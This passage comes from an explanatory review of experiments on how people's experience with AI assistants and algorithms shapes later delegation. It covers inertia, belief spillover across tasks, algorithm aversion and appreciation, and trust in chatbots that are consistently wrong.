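Some participants explained their choice without mentioning any savings. One used AI "because it was there", and another "because I was already using the chatbot". These answers suggest inertia, a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its value. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out inertia, and add that the effect on people's behaviour would be the same. Other features of the experiment could also have led people to choose AI again. Those who started with the chatbot had learned how the chat window worked, and they may have assumed they were supposed to keep using it because the researchers had just required them to.

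People were returning to web search in the same way before chatbots. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016) describes an experiment by the psychologist Benjamin Storm in which one group answered questions from memory and another looked up the answers online. Both groups then got easier questions and could choose to use Google. Those who had searched before were more likely to search again, even when they had to get up from a sofa and use a slow, old iPod touch. So the convenience of a tool that is already open cannot fully explain the repeated use, at least for web search.

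Psychologists have seen the same thing with reminders. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people had to rely either on reminders or on their own memory, and tended to keep to the same method once they were free to choose. The review also covers experiments in which participants earned fewer points for items they remembered with a reminder, for example 6 points per item instead of 10. They chose reminders more often than was best for their scores. This bias was stable in individuals over time, so their choices reflected a lasting preference as well as what they had just done.

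People who had done two tasks alone were no more inclined than the control group to continue alone, which suggests that inertia does not fully explain the chatbot result. But the control group may already have thought of an easy task as something to do oneself, in which case inertia could not have increased that preference much.

Repeating a choice can also be less mindless than it looks. Weis and Kunde (2023), in *Perseveration on cognitive strategies*, tested whether people stick to one method out of habit or because it works better for them. Participants saw two shapes at different angles and judged whether one was a mirror image of the other. They could turn a shape in their heads or press keys to turn it on the screen. In earlier experiments where people could use either their own mind or an outside aid, 54% of participants used a single method in more than nine out of ten trials.

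Weis and Kunde had 54 people practise both methods over several hundred trials, and adjusted the keys so that each person would perform equally well with either method. This equalised accuracy, but the keys were still about half a second faster. When people could then choose, they used the keys in 63% of trials. People for whom the keys were a second faster used them 22 percentage points more often than people for whom both methods were equally fast. In a second experiment with another 54 people, the researchers added a half-second delay to the keys. People then used the keys 53% of the time, and their use no longer varied with the remaining differences in speed.

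The researchers conclude that people can stop sticking to one method when both work equally well. The evidence is weak because the samples were small and the main measure of a split into two camps only dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, just below the usual threshold of 0.55. The link with speed in the first experiment is more informative. A difference of half a second was enough to influence people who had tried both methods many times. Participants in the chatbot experiment had done only two tasks, both by one method, so they had little chance to find out that the other was quicker.

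This suggests a way to separate inertia from the speedup illusion. Researchers could have people do similar tasks with and without the chatbot, show them their times, and then let them choose. If people who had started with the chatbot kept using it just as often after seeing that it was slower, a false belief about speed could not be the reason.

Such an experiment would still cover only tasks that take a few minutes at most, and the existing one measured the choice immediately after the first use. People may also misjudge time on longer work. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to speed them up but were 19% slower with them. However, that trial used tools from early 2025 and did not test whether using them led the developers to choose them again.

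### Choosing an AI as a listener

Research on emotional support shows whether using AI can lead people to choose it again even when they don't expect it to save time, since someone who wants to talk about a bad week has little reason to care which listener is faster. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner, regardless of preference, and the two exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

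After talking with either an AI or a person, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for the next time they had something emotional to discuss. Of those who had talked with an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking with an AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but participants' preferences before the conversation suggest a different interpretation.

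| Assigned partner | Number of people | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Person | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share of people choosing AI fell by almost 17 points among those who had talked with a human but hardly changed among those who had talked with an AI. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from human contact making AI less attractive. The before and after figures are not perfectly comparable, because the first question offered "another participant" and the later one a "human stranger". The groups also differed somewhat from the start, perhaps because the researchers moved people to the AI when no human partner was free within three minutes and had to exclude more of the human conversations. Every group had a conversation, so the experiments cannot show how much either kind changed people's choices compared with having none.

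Participants' ratings of the partners suggest why talking with a person had such an effect. Before the conversation, people's choices depended mostly on how emotionally supportive and how judgmental they expected each partner to be. Those who then talked with a person rated them 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who talked with an AI rated it 1.07 points higher for emotional support. Both groups had underestimated their partner in some respect and corrected this after the conversation. This looks more like learning than inertia, although a five-minute conversation gives people little to learn from.

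Shi and colleagues also followed 981 people who used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They told some participants to discuss personal topics and others to discuss impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. At the beginning and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name both a chatbot and a human. Overall, the share naming a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share naming a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

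These changes depended on what people had talked about. The share of people naming a chatbot rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the group with personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the group with a free choice. In the group with impersonal topics, it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. People in this last group had used ChatGPT every day for a month but were no more inclined to confide in it, which is evidence against the idea that habitual use alone leads people to use an assistant for other purposes.

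Shi and colleagues describe the shift toward AI as occurring only when conversations turned personal. But preference for AI rose almost as much in the group that could choose its own topics, even though fewer than a tenth of its conversations were about emotional support. Occasional personal conversations may be enough to produce the shift, or choosing one's own topics may matter in some other way.

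This study's final survey came at the end of a month of required use, which avoids the problem of measuring a preference only minutes after a first conversation but does not show whether the change lasted once people could stop. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or did too few of the daily tasks and surveys to count, and those who found the conversations tiresome were probably more likely to leave. The study also measured stated preferences rather than whom people actually turned to.

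These results concern whom people choose to consult about their private lives. That choice can come before delegating a decision, but it is a different act. Someone can tell a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister without asking it whether to apologise or intending to do what it suggests.

### Delegating lottery choices

An experiment by the economists Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a co-author is closer to strict delegation, because the algorithm's choice is final. TWI, an economics institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland, summarises the results. Participants repeatedly chose between lotteries and could let an algorithm choose for them, much as an investor might use an automated adviser. One algorithm picked the lottery with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. The other tried to predict what a person would want from their earlier choices,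 while avoiding clearly bad options.

Most people were willing to delegate to the expected-value algorithm from the start, and clearly fewer delegated to the one that modelled their preferences. In later rounds, people mostly kept to their initial choice. At first sight this looks like a strong carryover effect, in which delegating once leads people to delegate again.

Stable preference explains the pattern at least as well as inertia does. Participants chose for themselves whether to delegate in the first round, so those who kept delegating may have liked the idea from the start. Random assignment would solve this selection problem. The difference between the two algorithms was also there at the beginning, before anyone had a history of delegating that could carry over. Inertia may have added to the effect of preference, but the consistency of people's choices cannot show how much.

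People's choices after a bad result are more revealing. If the expected-value algorithm has to choose between a certain £7 and an 80% chance of £10, it takes the gamble, which is worth £8 on average, and one time in five the person gets nothing. Because chance decides when that happens, a zero payoff is something like a small random experiment within the larger one. People who had delegated to the algorithm that modelled their preferences were more likely to abandon it after a zero payoff, but those who had used the expected-value algorithm were not.

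The researchers could rule out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as the main reason people treated the two algorithms differently. People may have understood the expected-value rule well enough to see a zero payoff as bad luck, but had little except the payoff by which to judge an algorithm said to follow their preferences. Either way, recent experience made people less likely to delegate some later decisions.

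## How beliefs about accuracy carry from one task to the next

People who use an assistant learn something about how often it is right, and they may apply this to a task where it does not hold. This is called belief spillover. For example, good grammar corrections may make someone think better of an assistant's career advice. Belief spillover is separate from misjudged time savings, since someone can know exactly how long an assistant takes and still be wrong about how good its answers are.

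### One assistant and three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, followed people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one decision to the next. They had 240 American adults do three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The tasks were deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each participant completed ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200 trials. On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or delegate to the AI.

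The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30% were correct for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and placed the errors at random within each task. They chose these figures to make the tasks clearly different. The figures do not describe current assistants, which are usually good at grammar.

After each trial, participants saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own answer if they had given one. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. They also answered this question before the first trial of each task, so the researchers could compare each person's estimate at the end of one task with their estimate at the start of the next. The researchers used all six orders of the three tasks, so each task came first, second and third equally often.

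### Bayesian updating within a task

To judge whether people learned enough from each answer, Biswas and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. They used a version called the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of imaginary earlier trials. Someone who thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, with a prior weight of 10, reasons as though they had already seen it get seven answers right and three wrong. If it then makes an error, they have seen seven right answers out of 11, and their belief should fall to 63.6%. In general:

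change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (prior weight + number of real trials)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and the number of real trials includes the latest one. In the example, the error changes the belief by (0 − 0.70)/11, or about −0.064. A correct answer would have raised it by 0.30/11, or about 0.027. A person who expects an AI to be right most of the time should react more strongly to an error than to a success, because the error is more surprising.

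The prior weight differs from person to person. The researchers estimated it by asking participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. Someone who would go from 70% to about 73% after a correct answer, and to about 64% after an error, has a prior weight of 10. (The gap between the two answers is one divided by the prior weight plus one, here 1/11 or about nine points.)

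Participants moved their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. The estimate was 52% of the full step in the strictest analysis and 47% to 49% in the others. The person in the example would lower their belief by about 0.032 after the error instead of 0.064. Over a whole task, the difference adds up:

| Evidence, starting from 70% with a prior weight of 10 | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief with half-strength updating |
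|---|---|---|
| One error | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| One correct answer | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Ten answers, three of them correct | 50% | 60% |

After ten grammar trials, this person would still think the AI was right 60% of the time, twice its true rate, and would take that impression into the next task.

The finding depends on how accurately people answered the hypothetical questions. If they exaggerated how far a single answer would move them, the researchers will have assigned too little weight to their prior beliefs and expected too large an update. The study shows only that participants moved about half as far as their own forecasts implied. Many of the forecasts also failed the researchers' quality checks, so the strictest analysis covers only 3,430 updates. The looser analyses cover up to 6,560 and give nearly the same result, so the choice of participants is unlikely to explain it.

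### How much carries over

Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3.0 points higher in the main statistical model, and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. They also seem to have had little idea in advance of which tasks the AI would do well. After adjustment for their earlier beliefs, they expected it to be slightly worse at picture questions than at grammar, though it was right three times as often. (The difference was not significant.)

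This correlation does not prove that experience with one task changed what people expected in the next, because it has the same weakness as the company records discussed earlier. An optimist will give high numbers at the end of one task and the start of another, even if neither belief influenced the other. General attitudes did matter a good deal here, with each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation going with a starting belief 8.4 points higher.

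When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carryover shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer significant. This estimate is probably too low because each person moved to a new task only twice. Someone who began the second task with an unusually high belief would tend to end it with a high one too. If their belief then returned to normal at the start of the third task, a high belief at the end of one task would seem to lead to a lower belief in the next, hiding some of the real carryover.

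The random order of the tasks allows a better test because it made the AI's accuracy in the previous task unrelated to a participant's personality. For each additional percentage point of accuracy in the previous task, participants began the next one expecting the AI to be 0.088 points more accurate. People who had just seen the AI get 90% of answers right would expect about five points more accuracy in a new task than people who had just seen it get 30% right (the margin of error runs from roughly three to eight points). Experience did affect beliefs about the next task, but a very large difference in performance had only a modest effect. Part of this effect could come from the tasks themselves, since the AI was always bad at grammar and always good at pictures.

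Biswas and colleagues stress that the AI's actual accuracy had no effect on participants' starting beliefs in the next task once they adjusted for what participants believed at the end of the previous one. Actual accuracy can still matter, because if people learn from what they see, it should change their beliefs during one task and, through them, their expectations in the next. Adjusting for those beliefs will then remove its effect.

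### Would a rational person start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would reset their beliefs about an AI between tasks, so they treat any carryover as irrational. That assumption holds only if an AI's performance on one task gives no information about its performance on another. But a person who does not know how capable an AI is learns something about its general ability when it fails at grammar, just as a manager learns something about a new employee from the first job the employee does badly.

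How much should carry over depends on how strongly a person thinks the abilities go together. Suppose they believe that, among the systems they might be using, accuracy varies by about the same amount on both tasks, with a correlation of ρ between them. In the simplest model, where both accuracies follow a normal distribution:

change in belief about the second task = ρ × change in belief about the first task

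With a correlation of 0.3, someone who finds the assistant 10 points better at grammar than expected should raise their estimate of its trip planning by 3 points. The observed carryover of 3 to 4 points is thus about what a rational person would show if they thought the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.4, which is a plausible assumption for two functions of the same software. Spillover is a mistake only to the extent that it exceeds what the true correlation justifies, and ignoring a real correlation is also a mistake.

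In this experiment, the AI's accuracy in one task was negatively related to its accuracy in the next. It was 30% accurate in one task, 60% in another and 90% in a third, so its accuracy averaged 75% in the task after its worst one and 45% in the task after its best. Participants who expected its accuracy to stay similar were therefore misled. But nobody had told them how the accuracies were arranged, and they could not have worked it out before the end. So although the experiment is good evidence that people carry expectations from one task to the next, it is only weak evidence that doing so is irrational.

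How much one success with a consumer assistant should raise a person's trust in it for another task depends on the tasks and on what the person already knows about the assistant. Correcting an email well is good evidence that the assistant can correct a cover letter, but not that it can advise on whether to accept a job offer, which depends on facts about the person's life and the employer that the assistant may not have. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year already has a fair idea of how capable it is, so one more good correction should hardly change their opinion of its other work.

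### From belief to delegation

Participants who thought the AI more accurate were more likely to delegate. Rating its accuracy 10 points higher was associated with about 1.2 times the odds of delegating, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. Participants who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to delegate. In a model that included both measures, the odds rose by about 21% for 10 extra points of belief in the AI's accuracy and fell by about 14% for 10 extra points of self-confidence.

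Participants' decisions to delegate depended on the type of question as well as on how accurate they believed the AI to be. At the same level of belief, the odds of delegating were more than three times as high for picture questions as for grammar questions. Some participants may have found the pictures harder, or felt they ought to be able to judge a sentence themselves.

Seeing the AI succeed 90% of the time instead of 30% raised people's starting belief about accuracy on the next task by about five points. As a rough estimate based on the researchers' model, that increase would raise a 50% chance of delegating to a little over 52%. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, starting with a chatbot rather than alone raised later use by about 17 percentage points. The tasks were different, but the effect of beliefs about accuracy seems much too small to explain an increase that large.

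The true effect could be larger than this estimate. People's ratings of accuracy are imprecise, which makes the link between belief and delegation look weaker than it is. Biswas and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after every trial, so those who saw the AI fail at grammar knew it had failed. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually sees only a fluent reply. If they assume every unchecked answer is correct, they could come to believe the chatbot is far more accurate than any of these participants believed the AI to be, and so delegate more to it on the next task.

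### Choice independence

Some researchers look for spillover in people's choices instead of their stated beliefs by testing a principle called choice independence. Suppose a doctor would let an AI diagnose common illnesses if it were good at diagnosing both common and rare ones. If its record on rare illnesses is no evidence of its accuracy on common ones, she should still let it diagnose common illnesses when it is good at those but bad at rare ones. The principle comes from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion.

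In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested the principle with 611 people from the United States and Britain. Participants played farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. They got a hint for the easy crop, which was to concentrate on the wind and ignore the temperature, but had to find the pattern for the hard crop themselves.

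Participants first studied 20 examples of each crop, with the AI's predictions and errors, and then practised for ten rounds with feedback. Ten more rounds determined their bonus. In each of these, they made their own prediction for each crop and could replace either one with the AI's, which they could not see. Some groups had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. Others had one that was just as good for one crop but made large systematic errors for the other. The researchers also varied how chance affected the water the crops needed. Some groups had small random deviations in every round, and others had large ones in about one round in five.

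The table gives the share of predictions that participants delegated for a crop on which the AI was as good as it could be.

| Crop | Random deviations | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

For the easy crop, participants delegated 11 percentage points less often when the AI was bad at the hard crop. This cost them money, because their own predictions for the easy crop were off by about eight or nine units on average and the AI's by about three. For the hard crop, the drop from 78% to 73% could be due to chance. The rise from 71% to 82% was significant, with people delegating more to an AI that had failed at the easy crop.

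Erlei and colleagues did not expect this reversal. Participants in that group trusted the AI less in general but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop. The contrast between its poor predictions for one crop and its excellent ones for the other may have influenced them. If so, people who notice that an assistant performs unevenly do not always trust it less on every task, and may even rely on it more for what it does well.

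The fall in delegation for the easy crop is harder to justify than the carryover in the three-task experiment, where participants had to form an expectation about a task they had not yet seen the AI do. The farmers had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions for the easy crop, so its record on the other crop should have added little. They may still have judged its performance on the two crops together, because both tasks involved predicting a crop's water needs from the same three numbers.

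When deviations were large and rare, participants delegated the easy crop less often, even though their estimates of the AI's accuracy for that crop had not changed significantly. But they rated the AI as less reliable and less trustworthy overall. A person may know that an assistant is good at a task and still avoid using it because of a poor general impression. Asking about the assistant's accuracy on that task would not reveal this impression.

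The same group looked for this effect with a real language model in *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025). They asked 32 bilingual writers to each write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. The writers could use an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that followed instructions better in English than in Spanish. Writers who began in English asked it to generate new English text a total of 28 times, compared with ten times for those who had already used it in Spanish.

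The researchers concluded that the model's weaker Spanish had lowered the writers' opinion of its English. Inertia would also explain the results, since writers who began in Spanish used the text generator little in both languages, while those who began in English used it more in both. With only 16 writers in each group, a few heavy users could also have produced much of the gap. Using the generator less did not appear to hurt the Spanish-first writers. When other people read the advertisements and decided how much to donate, the two groups' English texts raised about the same amount.

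### From one algorithm to another

A bad experience with one system can also affect what people expect from another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 people, on how readers generalise from news of a failure in a public service. In one, participants read about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half learned that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person in Kentucky was to miscalculate disability benefits.

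The average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in technology. The gap remained when the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations are wrong. People who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms were no less prone to generalise than those who scored badly.

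Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to how people think about groups. Participants saw algorithms as much more alike than human officials (average similarity ratings of 5.60 and 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers described the failing algorithm or official as one of a varied group. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that people dislike algorithms or hold them to a higher standard.

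These experiments measured what people expected of an algorithm, not whether they chose to use one. They also had no comparison group that read about no failure, so they cannot show how much reading about a failure changed people's expectations. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) examined willingness to use algorithms in an experiment with several tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people who had dealt with one poorly performing algorithm became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to a loss of "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

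As with a single assistant, whether it is a mistake to generalise from one system to another depends on what they have in common. Longoni and colleagues point out that American agencies buy their algorithms from various companies or build their own, so the failure of an algorithm in Arkansas is poor evidence about one in Kentucky. Consumer apps are often more closely related than they look. If two of them run on the same language model, someone who catches one inventing a legal case has good reason to suspect the other.

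Both studies concern failures, which make people more cautious. Neither tested whether success with one assistant makes people too confident in another, which is the more important question for over-reliance.

### Beliefs that follow the wish to delegate

Wanting to delegate a decision can also shape what people believe about an AI, although the assumption so far has been that the belief comes first. Someone who would rather not make a decision has a reason to believe that the AI will make it well.

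In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied this with a choice between two real donations, one paying for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it. Some could delegate to an AI, and others to another participant. The researchers didn't tell them how the delegate would decide, and those who delegated never learned the result.

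In a first study with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when they could hand the choice to an AI and 6.75% when they could hand it to a person. In a second study with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%. To vary the stakes in the second study, the researchers told some participants that one choice in ten would lead to an actual donation, and others that the exercise was hypothetical. After deciding, everyone rated three statements about AI from 1 to 5, including one that AI can make good moral decisions.

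| Available delegate | Stakes | Share who delegated | Average rating of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Real | 29.7% | 2.81 |
| AI | Hypothetical | 25.9% | 2.63 |
| Person | Real | 15.9% | 2.47 |
| Person | Hypothetical | 20.7% | 2.47 |

People rated AI's moral capability highest when they could delegate a real decision to it. When they could delegate to a human instead, the stakes did not affect their opinion of AI. Hüholt and Szech infer that participants adjusted their beliefs to justify handing off an uncomfortable responsibility.

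This argument depends on random assignment, because people who think well of AI may be more willing to delegate to it. That could explain why participants who delegated to the AI rated it higher than those who decided for themselves, and why this gap was about 0.7 points larger than the one with a human delegate. The researchers therefore compared the full randomly assigned groups, including the people who had not delegated.

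Something other than self-justification could also explain the result. Participants who learned that an AI might decide about real donations could reasonably have concluded that the researchers had checked its fitness for the task. People in the hypothetical groups had less reason to think this. The effect was small, at 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and even the highest average was below the midpoint, so most participants did not persuade themselves that AI was a good moral judge.

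The reasons people gave fit either explanation. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. People more often admitted wanting to be rid of the decision when they delegated to a human stranger, whereas with an AI they could say that it was more competent. They had no information about the competence of either the AI or the stranger.

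If people do talk themselves into trusting an AI, the link between belief and delegation in the three-task experiment is harder to interpret. Biswas and colleagues recorded each belief before the decision it was meant to predict, but a participant who was tired of grammar questions and wanted to delegate the next one could have raised their estimate of the AI's accuracy to justify doing so. Regular feedback limits this kind of wishful thinking, because a participant who has just seen the AI get seven out of ten answers wrong will find it hard to believe that it is good. People making a moral choice or a decision about a job don't get that kind of feedback.

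Hüholt and Szech's participants made only one decision, so nobody knows whether those who came to think better of the AI would have delegated more readily the next time. Real stakes raised agreement with the general statement that AI can make good moral decisions more than they raised agreement with the statements about choosing between donations. A belief that people adopt to excuse delegating one decision may therefore be broad enough to excuse delegating others.

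## How errors and longer experience change later delegation

In several of the experiments described so far, using an AI once made people more inclined to use it again. But older research on forecasting found that people became less willing to hand decisions to an algorithm after seeing it perform. If that were generally true, growing delegation would correct itself, because every assistant makes mistakes and users would delegate less as they noticed them.

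### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known evidence comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used facts such as test scores and interview ratings to predict real former students' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

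The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made forecasts for 15 students and then saw the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each of those forecasts that was within five percentiles of the truth.

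The model's forecasts for those ten students were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own forecasts, and would have earned $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them.

| Results seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
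|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point, but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

This is strong evidence that experience can reduce later delegation, because the researchers assigned the first exposure at random, included a control group and gave everyone a free choice afterwards. However, the people who saw only the model's forecasts watched it rather than using it for their own decisions. They also made a single choice for all ten students, a few minutes after seeing the errors.

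The same effect appeared in all four experiments that varied what people had seen. In one, 1,036 people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half of theirs. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had.

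Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. People in the control group expected it to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. Those who had seen it perform lowered their estimate to about 15. Their mistake was to then choose their own forecasts, which were exactly right for only about two states. An assistant that turns out to be worse than expected may still do better than the person would alone.

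### Being able to change the output

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

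The amount of control made little difference as long as participants had some. In another experiment, 71% chose the model when they could move its forecasts by ten percentiles, 68% when they could move them by two, and 47% when they could not change them.

In the earlier experiments, people chose before they had used the model. The last experiment, with 818 people, tested what people chose after using it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to either accept the model's forecasts for ten students or adjust them, then told participants how large their errors had been and how much they had earned. For the next ten students, participants could use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them, or work without the model.

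Most people in every group chose to adjust the model's forecasts. But 30% of those who had been able to adjust them earlier chose to use them unchanged this time, compared with 12% of those who had not. So people who had first used the model as an adviser were more willing to delegate to it completely. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the process may have improved people's opinion of the model, or that making forecasts themselves had shown them how hard the task was. People who had to accept the model's forecasts had less chance to learn this because they had only looked at them.

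Delegating more was not over-reliance here. In the second round, people who used the model's forecasts unchanged were off by 18.2 percentiles on average, and people who worked alone by 24.5. (They had chosen their own method, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the people.)

A consumer assistant is usually closer to the adjustable model, since people can edit its draft, ask for another or ignore part of its advice. Chatbot users may therefore be slower to give up on the assistant after an error than participants in the 2015 experiments were. Being able to edit a draft may make users more comfortable with the assistant without making them better at finding its mistakes.

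### Why other experiments found the opposite

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds (one pound below the true weight) and then guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the estimate when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. The researchers found similar gaps when people predicted the chart positions of songs or how attractive one stranger would find another.

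Logg and her co-authors also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the experiment on attraction. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice more weight, but people gave it less.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants tended to favour an algorithm they had not seen make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen their algorithm make a mistake either, also chose it more often than the human forecaster.

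Another difference is that Logg's participants mostly compared an algorithm with other people, while most of Dietvorst's compared it with themselves. When Logg and colleagues tested 403 people using materials from the 2015 experiments, participants preferred the algorithm less strongly if the alternative was their own estimate rather than a stranger's. This matters for follow-on decisions because the usual alternative to asking an assistant again is to decide alone.

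The experiments also gave participants different kinds of choice. Someone who gives advice a weight of 0.45 still gives their own estimate more than half the weight, whereas Dietvorst's participants in 2015 had to choose one source for all their forecasts. A person could reasonably use some of an algorithm's advice and still refuse to let it decide.

### Feedback in conversations with chatbots

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell a good chatbot from a bad one without seeing the correct answers. Participants discussed five questions with a language model, on physics, probability and similar subjects, each with two possible answers. In a separate trial, students got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

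Participants first answered alone, then talked with the model for up to five minutes and answered again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

| Feedback after each conversation | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
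|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied much less on the model that had misled them. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right. The participants could not judge the advice from their own knowledge, and they did not seem able to tell from the conversations which model was reliable.

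Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall after evidence of errors, rather than build up as a model proved helpful. This fits the forecasting experiments, in which people favoured the algorithm until they saw its results. But a real assistant is rarely wrong every time, so feedback would be less clear. Participants also had to have the conversations, so the experiment measured how far they followed advice, not whether they would have started another conversation.

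Feedback can also increase trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who learned the outcomes gradually came to trust an accurate system more. After trusting it on a case where they would have done better themselves, they trusted it less on the next case, and their own performance suffered. These results come from exploratory analyses, but they suggest that people react to the latest outcome as well as to the whole record. Reacting to the latest outcome can be a mistake, because a system that is better than its user on average will still sometimes do worse.

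### Five rounds of a pricing game

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* followed people's choices over a longer period. Three hundred participants each ran an imaginary firm that competed with one other firm to sell the same product. The firm with the lower price got all the customers, and firms with equal prices split them. Participants played five games, usually against a new rival each time, and a typical game lasted about 20 rounds.

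A third of the participants always set their own prices. The others decided at the start of each game whether to adopt a pricing algorithm. Half of these could outsource their pricing to the algorithm, which then set every price until the game ended. For the other half, the algorithm only recommended prices, which they could override in any round.

Adoption ranged from 45% to 86%, depending on the group and the game. It averaged 29 percentage points higher when the algorithm only made recommendations than under outsourcing. This resembles the result with adjustable forecasts, although overriding the algorithm was free, so nobody had a financial reason to refuse its recommendations. Adoption fell in both groups over the five games, by about five percentage points a game under outsourcing and about two with recommendations.

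The algorithm started at 4, the highest price customers would pay, and dropped to 1 if the rival charged less. Once both firms had charged 1, it returned to 4. Two firms that both outsourced their prices to it would therefore share the largest possible profit. Although the algorithm had not malfunctioned, both firms outsourced in only about a quarter of the pairs after the first game. Prices were lower when one of the two firms set prices by hand.

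By the last game, prices averaged about 3.1 among people with no algorithm, 2.7 in the outsourcing group and 2.2 in the recommendation group. The researchers think players gave up on the algorithm partly because rivals undercut it and partly because people kept overriding its recommendations. Players saw prices and profits after every round, so they could see that something had gone wrong, but they could not easily tell whether the algorithm or the other firm was responsible.

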